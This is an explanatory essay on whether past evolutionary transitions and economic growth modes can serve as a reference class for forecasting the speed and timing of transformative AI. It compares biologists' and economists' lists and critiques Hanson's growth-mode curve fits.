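# Major evolutionary transitions as a reference class for forecasting transformative AI

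## The forecasting question and the form of the argument

Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) treat the arrival of powerful AI as the next in a short series of upheavals: the first self-copying molecules, complex cells, multicellular life, language, farming and industry. They use the earlier upheavals to estimate how suddenly the change will begin and how fast it will proceed. This approach is appealing because nobody has data on the arrival of powerful AI itself. But the series has about six members, three of them more than half a billion years old, and it is unclear how much anyone can learn from them about the next few decades.

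### What the forecast is about

The target of the forecast is usually called transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has used the term since 2016. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser writes that most people who encounter the definition underestimate how large a change it requires, partly because they have heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something much smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

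*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that it is far from obvious what would make a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, reports that one common measure is a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. If world product, the estimated value of everything the world produces in a year, grows at 3% a year, transformative AI by this measure would raise the rate to 30%. AI that raised it to 3.5% would not count, even though it would be worth trillions of dollars within a decade.

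Growth rates are easier to compare across long stretches of history when expressed as doubling times. A quantity growing at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. World product therefore doubles in about 23 years at 3% annual growth and in about 2.6 years at 30%. The speed-up factor is the old doubling time divided by the new one, which is about nine in this example.

Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so its doubling time never changes. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. For example, two economies might both start with an output of 100 and initially grow by 1% a year. The first keeps growing at 1%, while the second grows in proportion to its output, so its rate is 2% when output reaches 200 and 4% when it reaches 400. If Y is output after t years, the exponential economy follows dY/dt = 0.01Y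 and the hyperbolic one follows dY/dt = 0.0001Y², whose solution is Y = 100 / (1 − t/100).

| Years elapsed | Exponential economy | Hyperbolic economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 165 | 200 |
| 75 | 212 | 400 |
| 87.5 | 240 | 800 |
| 100 | 272 | infinite |

The hyperbolic doublings take 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and the formula reaches infinity at year 100. No real economy can grow to infinity, so anyone who fits a hyperbola to history has to expect it to break down before the final date. A single number can determine which of the two curves a model produces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* discusses a simple growth model in which an exponent α sets how output responds when inputs accumulate. If α is above 1, returns increase and output follows a hyperbola. If α is even slightly below 1, diminishing returns eventually set in and growth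 stays finite. Accumulation alone produces steady exponential growth only if α is exactly 1.

Takeoff speed is how quickly the world moves from AI with modest effects to AI with transformative effects. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) sets out two ways to measure it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls it slow if world output completes a doubling in four years before it first doubles in one. If output doubled between 2034 and 2038 and again during 2040, Christiano would call that slow. A jump straight from twenty-year doublings to a one-year doubling would be fast. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, which the world economy has never come near. Even a "slow"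 takeoff would therefore feel very quick to anyone living through it.

Other measures start from what AI can do. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures takeoff by the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson admits that the 20% is fairly arbitrary. In *Why AI Takeover Might Happen Before GDP Accelerates*, Daniel Kokotajlo objects to measuring takeoff by world product, because output is only loosely connected to what people worry about. His objection applies to the economic versions of the historical argument, which use world product as their measure.

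A change can also be fast without being sudden, passing through every intermediate stage and still being over in three years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but the slope is still too steep to ski down safely.

### Reasoning from past cases

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to predict a new one. Forecasting from the record of similar cases is called the outside view, and reasoning from the details of the new case is called the inside view. For example, engineers planning a city's metro line might take the inside view, add up the stages of the work, and estimate five years. If ten earlier lines of similar length took between six and fourteen years, with a median of nine, the outside view gives about nine. The engineers may know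 something special about their line, but the ten earlier teams presumably knew something special about theirs too.

The outside view works well in this example because there are ten cases and they are clearly the same kind of thing. Past upheavals are fewer, and they are not clearly the same kind of thing.

### The episodes and who counts them

| Episode | Approximate date | On biologists' lists? | On economists' lists? |
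|---|---|---|---|
| First replicators | More than 4.2 billion years ago | Yes, as the starting point | No |
| Complex cells | Between about 3.0 and 1.7 billion years ago | Yes | No |
| Multicellular life | By 1.6 billion years ago; widespread from 635–541 million | Yes | No |
| Language | By 135,000 years ago | On the broad lists only | No |
| Farming | From 12,000–11,000 years ago | No | Yes |
| Industry | From 300–200 years ago | No | Yes |

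Several of these dates are only bounds. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) dates the ancestor of all living cells to about 4.2 billion years ago, using genes that had duplicated before it existed. That ancestor had some 2,600 proteins, comparable to a modern bacterium, so the first simple replicators must be older. They can hardly be older than the collision that formed the Moon about 4.5 billion years ago, which would have sterilized Earth.

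Complex cells have a nucleus and make up animals, plants and fungi. Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, estimate that these cells began to assemble around 3.0 billion years ago. The merger with the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, the cell's energy-producing compartment, followed at about 2.2 billion, and the common ancestor of all living complex cells lived 1.8 to 1.67 billion years ago. A single date for the origin of complex cells therefore stands for a process that took more than a billion years. The fossil evidence is also open to interpretation. The oldest clear fossils of complex cells date from 1.67 to 1.63 billion years ago, according to Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, but the oldest that recognizably belong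 to the group that includes all living complex cells are just over a billion years old.

A forecaster could put the gap between complex cells and multicellular life at almost nothing or about a billion years, depending on which fossils mark each event. *1.63-billion-year-old multicellular eukaryotes from the Chuanlinggou Formation in North China* (Miao, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes fossil filaments made of many cells. *Impact of Chinese palaeontology on evolutionary research* places the worldwide appearance of abundant, complex multicellular organisms much later, between 635 and 541 million years ago.

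The human episodes are only somewhat better dated. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, argue that people had the capacity for language by 135,000 years ago at the latest, which does not date the first speech. *Let's go fishing* reports that the earliest domesticated cereals are 12,000 to 11,000 years old and that domestication arose independently in at least eleven regions. People in some places were cultivating wild cereals before that. *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* dates the end of the farming era to about 300 years ago. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, dates the start of the modern phase of growth to about 200 years ago.

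No standard list in biology or economics contains all six episodes. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry drew up the best-known biological list in 1995. They defined a major evolutionary transition as a change in how living things organize into reproducing units, or in how they store and pass on hereditary information. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives their eight entries in order: replicating molecules that came together in compartments, chromosomes, DNA and protein, complex cells, sex, multicellular life, colonies, and human societies. Szathmáry's later list has seven entries and still ends with human societies and language, according to *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions*. Many biologists now use a narrower concept, the transition in individuality, in which formerly independent reproducers become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole.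 Language does not meet this definition, as *The Evolution of Complex Multicellularity in Land Plants* notes, and neither does sex. None of these lists includes farming or industry.

The economists' list begins roughly where the biologists' list stops. It consists of growth modes, long periods in which output or population grows at a roughly constant percentage rate. Its main author is the economist Robin Hanson, whose *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) divides the human past into hunting, farming and industry. Others had already fitted curves to long population records. David Roodman, in an account for Open Philanthropy, traces the practice to Heinz von Foerster and colleagues in 1960 and to Michael Kremer, whose 1993 series went back a million years. Roodman credits Hanson as the first to treat economic output over such a span. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of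 The Singularity*, Hanson also suggests two much older eras, one of growing brains and one of a growing universe, but he calls both very speculative.

The six-part series therefore combines a list that biologists compiled to explain how living things came to be organized as they are with one that economists compiled to describe how fast output grew. No episode in the table clearly belongs on both lists.

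### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument from past transitions runs as follows:

1. The past shifts form one class. They resemble one another in some respect that matters for the forecast.
2. The class shows regularities, for example in how much faster things went after each shift, how abruptly it arrived or how long the wait was until the next.
3. AI would be a member of the class.
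4. The regularities will hold for the new member.

From these it follows that the change AI brings will have the speed, the suddenness or the timing that the regularities imply.

A critic needs to reject only one of the four premises. Someone might agree that farming and industry belong in the same class and that growth rose sharply after both, but see AI as one more invention of the industrial era, like electricity. Someone else might include AI in the class but doubt that a pattern with two or three instances will continue. A forecaster who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give all four together only about 41%. The other 59% is the chance that history can't guide the forecast in this way and the forecaster needs another basis for it, not the chance that change will be slow.

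The premise that transformative AI belongs to the reference class is less certain than the usual definition makes it look. The term usually means AI that changes the world as much as farming did, so such AI seems to qualify automatically on the economists' measure. But it is still uncertain whether any AI will have effects that large. Effects of that size also wouldn't qualify AI for the biologists' lists, which include naked mole-rat colonies but not the industrial revolution.

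A weaker form of the argument requires no precise regularity and no theory of causes. Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, includes a version it calls an ignorance perspective: growth has sped up greatly over history, nobody fully understands why, and so another speed-up deserves some probability. But this gives no estimate of how fast or sudden the speed-up would be. Hanson wants more than that, while conceding that only a fool would confidently expect every past pattern to continue. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson adds that it seems "pretty foolish to ignore the patterns we see".

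The full argument has three main versions, which differ mostly in the pattern they rely on. Hanson argues that each growth mode gave way to one many times faster, and that another such switch could lie ahead. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky focuses on new forms of optimization, such as natural selection and then human intelligence, and expects the next to be an AI that can improve its own design. The inventor Ray Kurzweil observes that milestones from the origin of life to the computer come ever closer together, and expects the gaps to keep shrinking.

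### How this differs from extrapolating AI trends

Most published AI forecasts use none of this and start instead from measurements of AI systems or of the computing power that goes into them. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, and that the length of task AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A forecaster can extend such a trend to estimate when it will cross some threshold. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) similarly works from capability milestones, including the full automation of coding.

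Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy uses such reasoning to estimate takeoff speed without appealing to farming or complex cells. Davidson guesses that AI able to perform all cognitive tasks needs about 10,000 times as much effective computing power in training as AI able to perform a fifth of them. (Effective computing power is physical computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms.) Human investment alone would increase effective computing power by about half a power of ten each year, so an increase of four powers of ten would take eight years. The estimate falls to five years when the model allows partly automated research to speed up further research, and the median is three years after Davidson accounts for uncertainty in the inputs.

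The two methods have different weaknesses. Trend extrapolation has plenty of data points, but they all come from one technology and mostly from the last fifteen years. It also assumes continuity, so, as Sarma and colleagues say, it cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. The argument from past transitions uses breaks in the trend as its data, but has only a handful of them. The methods also measure different things. Benchmarks measure what a system can do, whereas farming and industry are on the economists' list because of what happened to output and population. A technology can exist long before it has such effects. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across whole sectors trailed the first adoption by two to four decades. Davidson's model does extend its results to world product, but it relies on economic theory rather than the historical record to do so.

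Sarma and colleagues conclude that human-level AI has no precedent and that historical analogies are therefore of limited value. Hanson draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same lack of precedents, and counts the past shifts among the few concrete guides available. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because weak evidence deserves some weight where nothing stronger exists. Trends in benchmark scores are little help in predicting how an economy behaves once its growth leaves the range of the last two centuries.

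## What biologists mean by a major evolutionary transition

The biological half of the series goes back to Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), a book about why some living things are so much more complicated than others. In a companion article, *The major evolutionary transitions* (1995), they wrote that there is no theoretical reason to expect lineages to grow more complex with time, and no evidence that they do. Most bacterial lineages have stayed close to their ancient form. But an oak is more complex than an alga, which is more complex than a bacterium. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry proposed that a few changes in how life is organized account for the difference.

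### The theory of 1995

The book gives several marks of a major transition. The most important is that things which could once reproduce independently can afterwards do so only as parts of a larger whole. Mitochondria, for example, now multiply only inside cells, though their ancestor lived and divided on its own. Another mark is division of labour among the parts. A third is a new way of storing or passing on information, as when DNA replaced its chemical relative RNA as the material of genes. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, points out that nobody claimed every transition would show every mark.

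Maynard Smith and Szathmáry did not use importance as a criterion for major transitions. Herron (2021) notes in *What are the major transitions?* that they deliberately left out the move onto land, vision, flight and warm blood.

| Entry in 1995 | Place in Szathmáry's 2015 list | Do former independents now reproduce only as a whole? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying molecules gather in compartments | Kept, as the first cells | Yes |
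| Separate genes link into chromosomes | Folded into the first cells | Yes |
| DNA and protein take over from RNA | Kept, as the genetic code | Disputed |
| Complex cells | Kept, with plastids added as a separate entry | Yes |
| Sex | Folded into complex cells | Disputed |
| Multicellular life | Kept | Yes |
| Colonies with non-breeding castes | Kept | Yes |
| Human societies with language | Kept | Only in a loose sense |

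Joining a group is risky for the parts, because a member that takes the benefits and puts its own reproduction first can outbreed the rest. Okasha (2022), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution—A Philosophy-of-Science Perspective*, lists three conditions for a group to survive this. The parts need some immediate advantage from joining. Something such as kinship, policing or division of labour has to align their interests. And selection between groups has to outweigh selection within them, or the group will never evolve adaptations of its own.

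### What changed in 2015

Szathmáry's revision uses a scheme from the biologist Andrew Bourke, who divides each transition into the formation of a group, its maintenance and its later transformation. The scheme shortened the list of transitions, because some of the old entries looked like phases of others. The origin of chromosomes, for example, became a late phase in the origin of the first cells. Genes linked on a chromosome replicate at the same time, which ends most of the competition among them.

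Szathmáry no longer counts sex as a separate transition and instead includes it in the origin of complex cells. The two probably arose together, and a mating pair is a poor candidate for a new unit because pairs do not become building blocks of anything larger and they produce individual offspring, not more pairs. Szathmáry leaves open whether this change will last, since nobody yet has a detailed account of how complex cells began.

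Plastids, the compartments in which plants and algae capture sunlight, became a separate entry, which brought the list to seven after two of the original eight were removed. Like mitochondria, plastids descend from a bacterium that began living inside another cell, but they arrived far later, in a cell that was already complex. Similar events happened again when some complex cells swallowed others that already had plastids. An amoeba called *Paulinella* also seems to have acquired a different photosynthetic bacterium about 60 million years ago.

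Szathmáry also added a column for "limited" transitions, which have the usual features of a major transition but did not lead to a great diversification of life. Lichens, which are partnerships of fungi and algae, are an example. Szathmáry thinks some limited transitions may become major ones, given a few billion years.

### How the complex cell came together

Mills and colleagues write that complex cells arose from the merger of a bacterium and an archaeon, a microbe that looks much like a bacterium but belongs to a separate branch of life. Each could originally live and reproduce alone. The biologist David Queller calls such a union of unlike partners egalitarian because both keep reproducing within the new whole.

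How the bacterium got inside is still unclear. One account is that the host could already swallow other cells. The other is that only a cell with mitochondria had enough energy to evolve the machinery for swallowing. Szathmáry finds the energy argument weak. The largest bacterial genomes and the smallest genomes of complex cells overlap at around 10,000 genes, so a host without mitochondria could have had enough genes for that machinery. However, all the surviving complex cells that biologists once thought had never had mitochondria turned out either to have them or to have lost them.

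Once inside, the bacteria could have multiplied at the host's expense. Szathmáry uses the stochastic corrector model, which he first published in the 1980s, to explain how a partnership can survive such conflict. In the model, an early cell needs two kinds of gene, one of which copies itself faster than the other. If the cell holds six fast genes and four slow ones when it divides, and each daughter gets five at random, about one daughter in four will have more slow genes than fast ones. If cells with a balanced mixture grow best, selection among cells repeatedly offsets the effects of competition between genes inside them. According to Szathmáry, the same principle works for a host and a single kind of symbiont living inside it, even when the two don't divide in sync.

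The partners later became more tightly bound as their reproduction synchronized and most of the bacterium's genes moved into the host's nucleus. In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) say mitochondria are unlikely ever to regain their independence because of this transfer. But both partners still had to reproduce, since a host cannot produce a mitochondrion from scratch. In an egalitarian transition, the partners avoid conflict because each gets a fair share of reproduction.

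The merger supplied more energy per gene, so cells could evolve many more genes. The nucleus then separated the reading of genes from the building of proteins, which made more elaborate gene control possible. Szathmáry calls the gap between cells with and without a nucleus the biggest known discontinuity in evolution.

### How single cells became bodies

Multicellular life evolved when cells of the same kind formed groups, which Queller calls a fraternal transition. By Szathmáry's count, multicellularity has evolved more than twenty times, though only plants, animals and fungi evolved spectacular forms. Usually cells divide and stay together, but in a few lineages, such as slime moulds, separate cells come together to form a body. The first clumps were simply bigger than single cells, which may have made no difference to their survival in water. Size later brought advantages in feeding or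 dispersal.

Kinship is the main factor suppressing conflict. Cells that descend from one fertilized egg carry nearly identical genes, so a liver cell that leaves no descendants still helps to pass on its genes by keeping the body alive. Natural selection favors cooperation less strongly among cells that come together from different parents. Bodies also evolved controls on cell division, and many animals set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm early in development. After that, if a skin cell multiplies out of turn, its descendants die with the body. The separation is often incomplete, and in most multicellular organisms several cells can still give rise to offspring.

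Szathmáry adopts Okasha's three stages of this process. At first, a group's success is just the average success of its cells, so a clump does well if its cells divide a lot. Later, the group begins to count as an individual, but its success still rises and falls with that of its cells. In the last stage, the group's success no longer follows that of its cells. For example, if a mouse's cells divide as fast as they can, the mouse has cancer and won't have more young. Szathmáry argues that egalitarian unions such as the complex cell never reach the last stage, because neither partner's reproduction can fall to zero.

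Bodies with specialized cells also needed a new kind of inheritance. Liver cells and nerve cells have the same DNA, yet a dividing liver cell produces more liver cells. It passes on its state through chemical marks and other signals that control which genes are active. Biologists call this epigenetic inheritance, and it allowed cells to differentiate and take on different tasks in the body.

### Individuality and information

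Queller wrote in a review of the 1995 book that it was really two books, one about cooperation and one about inheritance. Szathmáry adopted the description and used "Two books in one" as a slide heading in *Major transitions 2.0 and human origins and evolution* (2019).

The book about cooperation deals with transitions in individuality. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* defines an individual as a stable, physically separate thing whose interdependent parts work towards common reproductive goals with little conflict among them. Bodies and complex cells fit this definition, and honeybee colonies arguably do too.

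Szathmáry distinguishes two kinds of system for storing and transmitting biological information: limited heredity, which can pass on only a few different messages, and unlimited heredity, in which the possible messages vastly outnumber all the individuals that will ever live. New systems tend to start out limited. Human language is unlimited. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ strings of ten words, and many of these make sense even though most are nonsense.

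Multicellular life involved both a change in information and the formation of a larger reproducing unit. Language involved a change in information, but it did not turn people into parts of a larger reproducing unit. The first people who could talk still had children much as their parents had, unlike mitochondria, which cannot reproduce outside a cell. Human groups also break up, merge and exchange members too readily to reproduce as wholes. Szathmáry concedes that these groups are too short-lived for a major transition "in a purely biological sense".

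He keeps human societies on the list anyway, and argues that they resemble new individuals in several ways. Language lets unrelated people negotiate who does what. Women past childbearing help raise their grandchildren, which makes them something like a non-breeding caste. Groups with useful customs flourish or other groups copy them, so selection can act on the culture of whole groups. The comparison with a caste is weak, because grandmothers have already had children, while many worker insects never reproduce. The point about culture is stronger, but it concerns the spread of customs, which can move from one group to another without the people who hold them.

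Specialists have not settled whether human society counts as a major transition. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) report proposals that human society already is, or may become, a unit that dominates its members as a body dominates its cells. Okasha discusses a suggestion that humans have "stalled" partway through such a transition, and warns that moderate cooperation may be stable rather than a stage on the way to something else.

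Farming and industry fail both tests. Farmers and factory workers reproduce as independently as hunters do, and neither way of life brought a new hereditary system, since genes and speech already existed. Farming changed the world enormously, but that doesn't make it a major transition, just as it didn't for flight. Writing and printing, which are arguably better candidates because they changed how information is passed on, are also missing from the 1995 and 2015 lists. Szathmáry mentions human agriculture only as one reason, along with medicine, why natural selection now has less influence on human biology and the most important changes are cultural.

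### One kind of event or several

If the list contains two kinds of event, it is unclear what we can learn from it as a whole. In *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, McShea and Simpson (2011) mainly complain that the entries have no common principle. Their verdict, which Herron quotes with approval, is "Enough is enough." They open the paper with Mark Twain's joke that if the Eiffel Tower stood for the history of the world, people would think it was built for the skin of paint at the top, which represents humanity's share of that history. They suspect a similar intuition behind much thinking about evolution.

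Herron reports that Maureen O'Malley and Russell Powell argued in 2016 that both the original and the revised list include events that don't meet a common set of criteria and leave out others that do. They also object to putting one-off events, such as the origin of complex cells, in the same class as events that happened many times. Saberi (2025) writes in *How to Relate Major Transitions in Life and Cognition?* that they propose giving up on a single coherent category and speaking instead of turning points with various evolutionary and ecological aspects.

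Herron would rather redefine the category to include only evolutionary changes that produce a new population of evolutionary individuals, meaning units on which natural selection can act. This definition excludes the genetic code and language, and adds lichens, corals and the Portuguese man o' war (a colony of many small animals). Sex is a borderline case, since mates often have conflicting interests and the death of one seldom means the death of the other. Herron compares the change with the 2006 decision that Pluto was not a planet, when astronomers had to either exclude it or admit many similar objects beyond Neptune.

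His proposal is fairly close to existing practice. Herron compares eight versions of the list published between 1974 and 2021, including his own. All eight include complex cells, multicellular life and insect-like societies. Only three include language or the related notion of memes, and two include the genetic code.

Herron replies to the objection about one-off events that nobody knows whether complex cells were a fluke, since something like them might have evolved elsewhere if the known merger had not happened. O'Malley and Powell also complain that a strict definition excludes enormously important events. Herron answers that importance is an outcome, which biologists measure in incompatible ways. If events must have large effects to count as transitions, nobody can use them to find out when transitions have large effects. A forecaster faces the same problem if they select past upheavals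 because the world changed so much afterwards, then infer from them that upheavals change the world.

Defenders of the narrow list say its members form a natural kind, a group whose members are similar in fact, not just grouped together by choice. Saberi relies on the philosopher Richard Boyd's version of this idea, in which the members of a kind share properties that tend to occur together for a reason. A biologist who finds a new unit made of formerly free-living parts can therefore expect to find cooperation and some division of labour, and can look for whatever limits conflict between the parts. The cases resemble one another because they are separate solutions to similar problems, like the wings of birds and bats, and not because of common descent.

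Szathmáry defends the broader list on different grounds. He regards its mix of new individuals and new kinds of inheritance as "a feature rather than a bug", because new kinds of inheritance often make new individuals possible. Bodies needed epigenetic inheritance, for example, and insect societies needed signalling. He argues that the genetic code also arose through a union. In his account, early cells with partly different codes merged, and once their proteins depended on both sets of coding machinery, neither set could reproduce without the other. Saberi replies that "information" means something different in DNA and in speech, and that the pressures that produced them have little in common.

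The transitions on the narrow list are more likely to be all one kind of event, though even the list's supporters don't expect it to explain much. Okasha accepts that general principles probably apply to all of them, but warns that principles broad enough to cover both the first cell and the first termite colony may explain little about either. Another drawback for forecasting is that Herron's definition excludes the only one of the original eight entries that concerned human history. It yields many more cases overall, but most of the additions are symbioses and colonies of small sea animals.

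### Changing the criterion: nervous systems

Barron and colleagues show how far a list can change when its criterion does. They are interested in cognition, so they look for changes in how a nervous system routes and stores information, and count those that altered what could evolve afterwards. They propose five:

1. Diffuse nerve nets without a brain, as in the freshwater animal hydra.
2. A central brain that takes in signals from the senses and sends out commands, as in flatworms.
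3. A brain with feedback loops, as in insects. Signals can circulate for a while, so the animal can learn connections between events separated in time.
4. Several looping systems that work in parallel on the same information, as in birds and mammals.
5. A brain that can represent and alter its own flow of control, as in humans. The comparison is with a computer program that rewrites its own code.

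Barron and colleagues suggest that each of these changes spread because it did an existing job more efficiently, and that the new abilities it made possible evolved later. Loops, for example, let a small network reuse its parts, where a network without loops would need more layers and more energy. The proposal is speculative, as they acknowledge, because brains do not fossilize.

The resulting list has almost nothing in common with the 1995 list. It omits complex cells, sex and bodies, and Barron and colleagues say their transitions involve no change in the unit that reproduces. The two lists nearly overlap only at the human end, where Barron and colleagues remain neutral on whether self-modifying thought required language or language required self-modifying thought. Lists that focus on cognition also differ from one another. Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka, who classify nervous systems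 by how animals learn, also arrive at five transitions, but theirs include the appearance of imagination. Barron and colleagues say such lists can't easily be mapped onto their own because they use different definitions of a transition.

Saberi concludes that transitions in life and transitions in cognition are separate kinds that don't overlap, and would move language to the cognitive side. Currie, in *Mass Extinctions as Major Transitions*, describes research on major transitions as usually "theory-led", meaning that a theory determines which evidence matters. Most disagreements about the list are theoretical in this way. Biologists can agree about what happened to mitochondria or to early human groups and still disagree about which of these events belong together. A forecaster who places AI among the major transitions therefore has to say which theory of transitions they are using.

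### Growth rates and dates

None of these lists uses speed as a criterion. The complex cell evolved slowly, but it would count as the same transition if it had taken only a thousand years. Barron and colleagues write that major transitions need not be sudden, inevitable or dramatic. The new form also doesn't have to displace the old. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that simpler and more complex organisms still live side by side, whereas industrial economies overtook farming ones.

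Szathmáry's 2015 table has columns for the phases of each transition, the change in individuality, the change in information and the limited cases, but none for dates, growth rates or population sizes. He asks whether biologists could one day build a "transitometer" that would show whether a lineage is 20% or 90% of the way through a transition, and thinks this may be possible if transitions behave like phase changes in physics.

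For now, he thinks biologists can recognize a transition that has begun by looking for independent reproducers that join up and benefit from one another's functions, together with some novelty in inheritance. They cannot tell in advance whether it will prove major or limited, because that depends on how its descendants diversify. Because most bacterial lineages have never gone through a transition, Okasha doubts that the record can show whether life has any built-in tendency towards transitions. To derive a speed-up factor from the complex cell, a forecaster would have to choose something to measure, such as population, biomass or the rate at which new species appear, and the biologists' theory gives no reason to prefer one over another.

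## Growth modes: hunting, farming, industry and a possible successor

A growth mode is defined only by a sustained rate of growth, whereas biologists do not use speed to identify major transitions. Hanson argues that the human economy has had only three growth modes in two million years, each more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If another such jump occurred, the world economy would double about every two weeks. In the May 2000 version of the paper, one of several, the argument starts from a long series of estimates of world product.

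### The data

Nobody measured world product before the last century or two, so the economic historian Brad De Long inferred it from estimates of past populations, using the fact that poor populations grow faster when each person produces more. Hanson used De Long's preferred series but replaced its three oldest data points with two newer estimates: 10,000 people around two million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The three he dropped relied on forty-year-old guesses from a single source. The resulting series has 54 data points, each expressing world product as the number of people it could support at subsistence.

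Very few of the 54 data points concern hunters. Population doubled about every 221,000 years between the two new estimates, and about every 247,000 years between the second estimate and the start of farming, when roughly four million people were alive. The two rates are close, but almost any history of booms and crashes could fit the same three points. The anthropologists who supplied the oldest estimate, working from genetic evidence, said only that they "cannot reject exponential growth" over the period, which is a weaker claim than that growth was exponential.

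### Two models

The simplest model of a sequence of growth modes is a sum of exponentials, each growing at its own constant rate from the beginning. Faster-growing terms start much smaller, so the total follows one term for a long time and then switches to the next.

A sum of four exponential terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years, fits the data with an average error of 1.8%. The 860-year term becomes the largest in 4700 BC, the 58-year term in 1730 and the 15-year term in 1903. Three of the four terms look like hunting, farming and industry, but Hanson has trouble interpreting the 58-year term. It seems to be needed only because a plain sum makes the switch from farming to industry too abrupt. Without it, the fit is visibly much worse.

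The second model replaces the sum with what economists call a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. It joins an old mode x and a new mode y like this:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The exponent a sets how gradual the switch is. If x grows at rate g_x and y at rate g_y, differentiating the formula gives the growth rate of the whole:

g = (x^a · g_x + y^a · g_y) / (x^a + y^a)

This is a weighted average of the two rates, and a determines how quickly the weight moves from the old mode to the new one. Suppose the new mode has become 1,000 times as large as the old. If a = 1, the formula is a plain sum and the new rate gets 99.9% of the weight. If a = 2.4, it gets practically all of it. If a = 0.094, it gets only 66%, and the economy still grows much more slowly than the new mode does. (Hanson writes that at a = 0 the two growth rates simply add. In fact the formula has no value there,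 and as a approaches zero the combined rate approaches the average of the two.)

A value above 1 means the modes substitute for each other. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, so farming largely replaced hunting. A value below 1 means the modes complement each other. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming.

Three exponentials joined in this way fit the data with an average error of 1.7%. Hanson adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

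| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Speed-up factor | Growth during the mode | a at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | 16 doublings | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 | 8.9 doublings | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 | 7.6 doublings | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 | more than 9.2 doublings | 0.094 |

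Hanson prefers this model but doesn't say why. It avoids the puzzling 58-year term but hardly fits better, since both models have eight adjustable numbers and the second model's total squared error is only 8.5% smaller. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complains that Hanson's paper, like nearly all of this literature, never systematically addresses how to measure goodness of fit.

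The year 2020 for the start of industrial dominance looks like a misprint. It puzzled Hal Finney (2000), who read an earlier draft on a mailing list and asked whether farming could still outweigh industry. Finney also doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years, since the American stock market had taken about 15 to 20 years to double for most of the twentieth century.

The date follows from the very low value of a. The weight on industry's growth rate takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%, from roughly 1806 to 2234, with the midpoint in 2020. The same rise took about 2,400 years for farming, but that is only about 1% of a hunting-era doubling. The two modes in the formula also can't be ordinary sectors, because when they are equal and a = 0.094, total output is 2^(1/0.094), or about 1,600, times either one. Hanson accepts that much of the economy outside farming must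 count as part of the "old" mode, which makes it harder to say what the old mode is.

### Why growth would come in modes

On this view, almost no human invention has changed the growth rate. Hanson's 2004 essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (reposted by Finney, 2004) lists language, fire, writing, cities, printing presses and steam engines among the innovations that only helped sustain an existing growth mode. Hanson also thinks too little is known about life before animals to estimate how fast it grew, so his analysis leaves out the first replicators, complex cells and the first multicellular bodies.

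Parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but they nearly always slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them. Very rarely, one part changes the economy so thoroughly that everything else speeds up to match. Hanson suggests that these changes didn't happen earlier because each new growth mode needs a minimum scale. Farming may have been impossible until there were enough hunters, and industry until there were enough farmers.

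If this is right, the next mode should exist as a small, fast-growing part of the economy before it affects the total. Hanson looks for signs of this in the last switch and finds one in science, though he calls the evidence weak. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. But important discoveries doubled every 20 years and the number of American engineers every 10, so a match with industrial growth could depend on which measure is chosen.

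### The forecast

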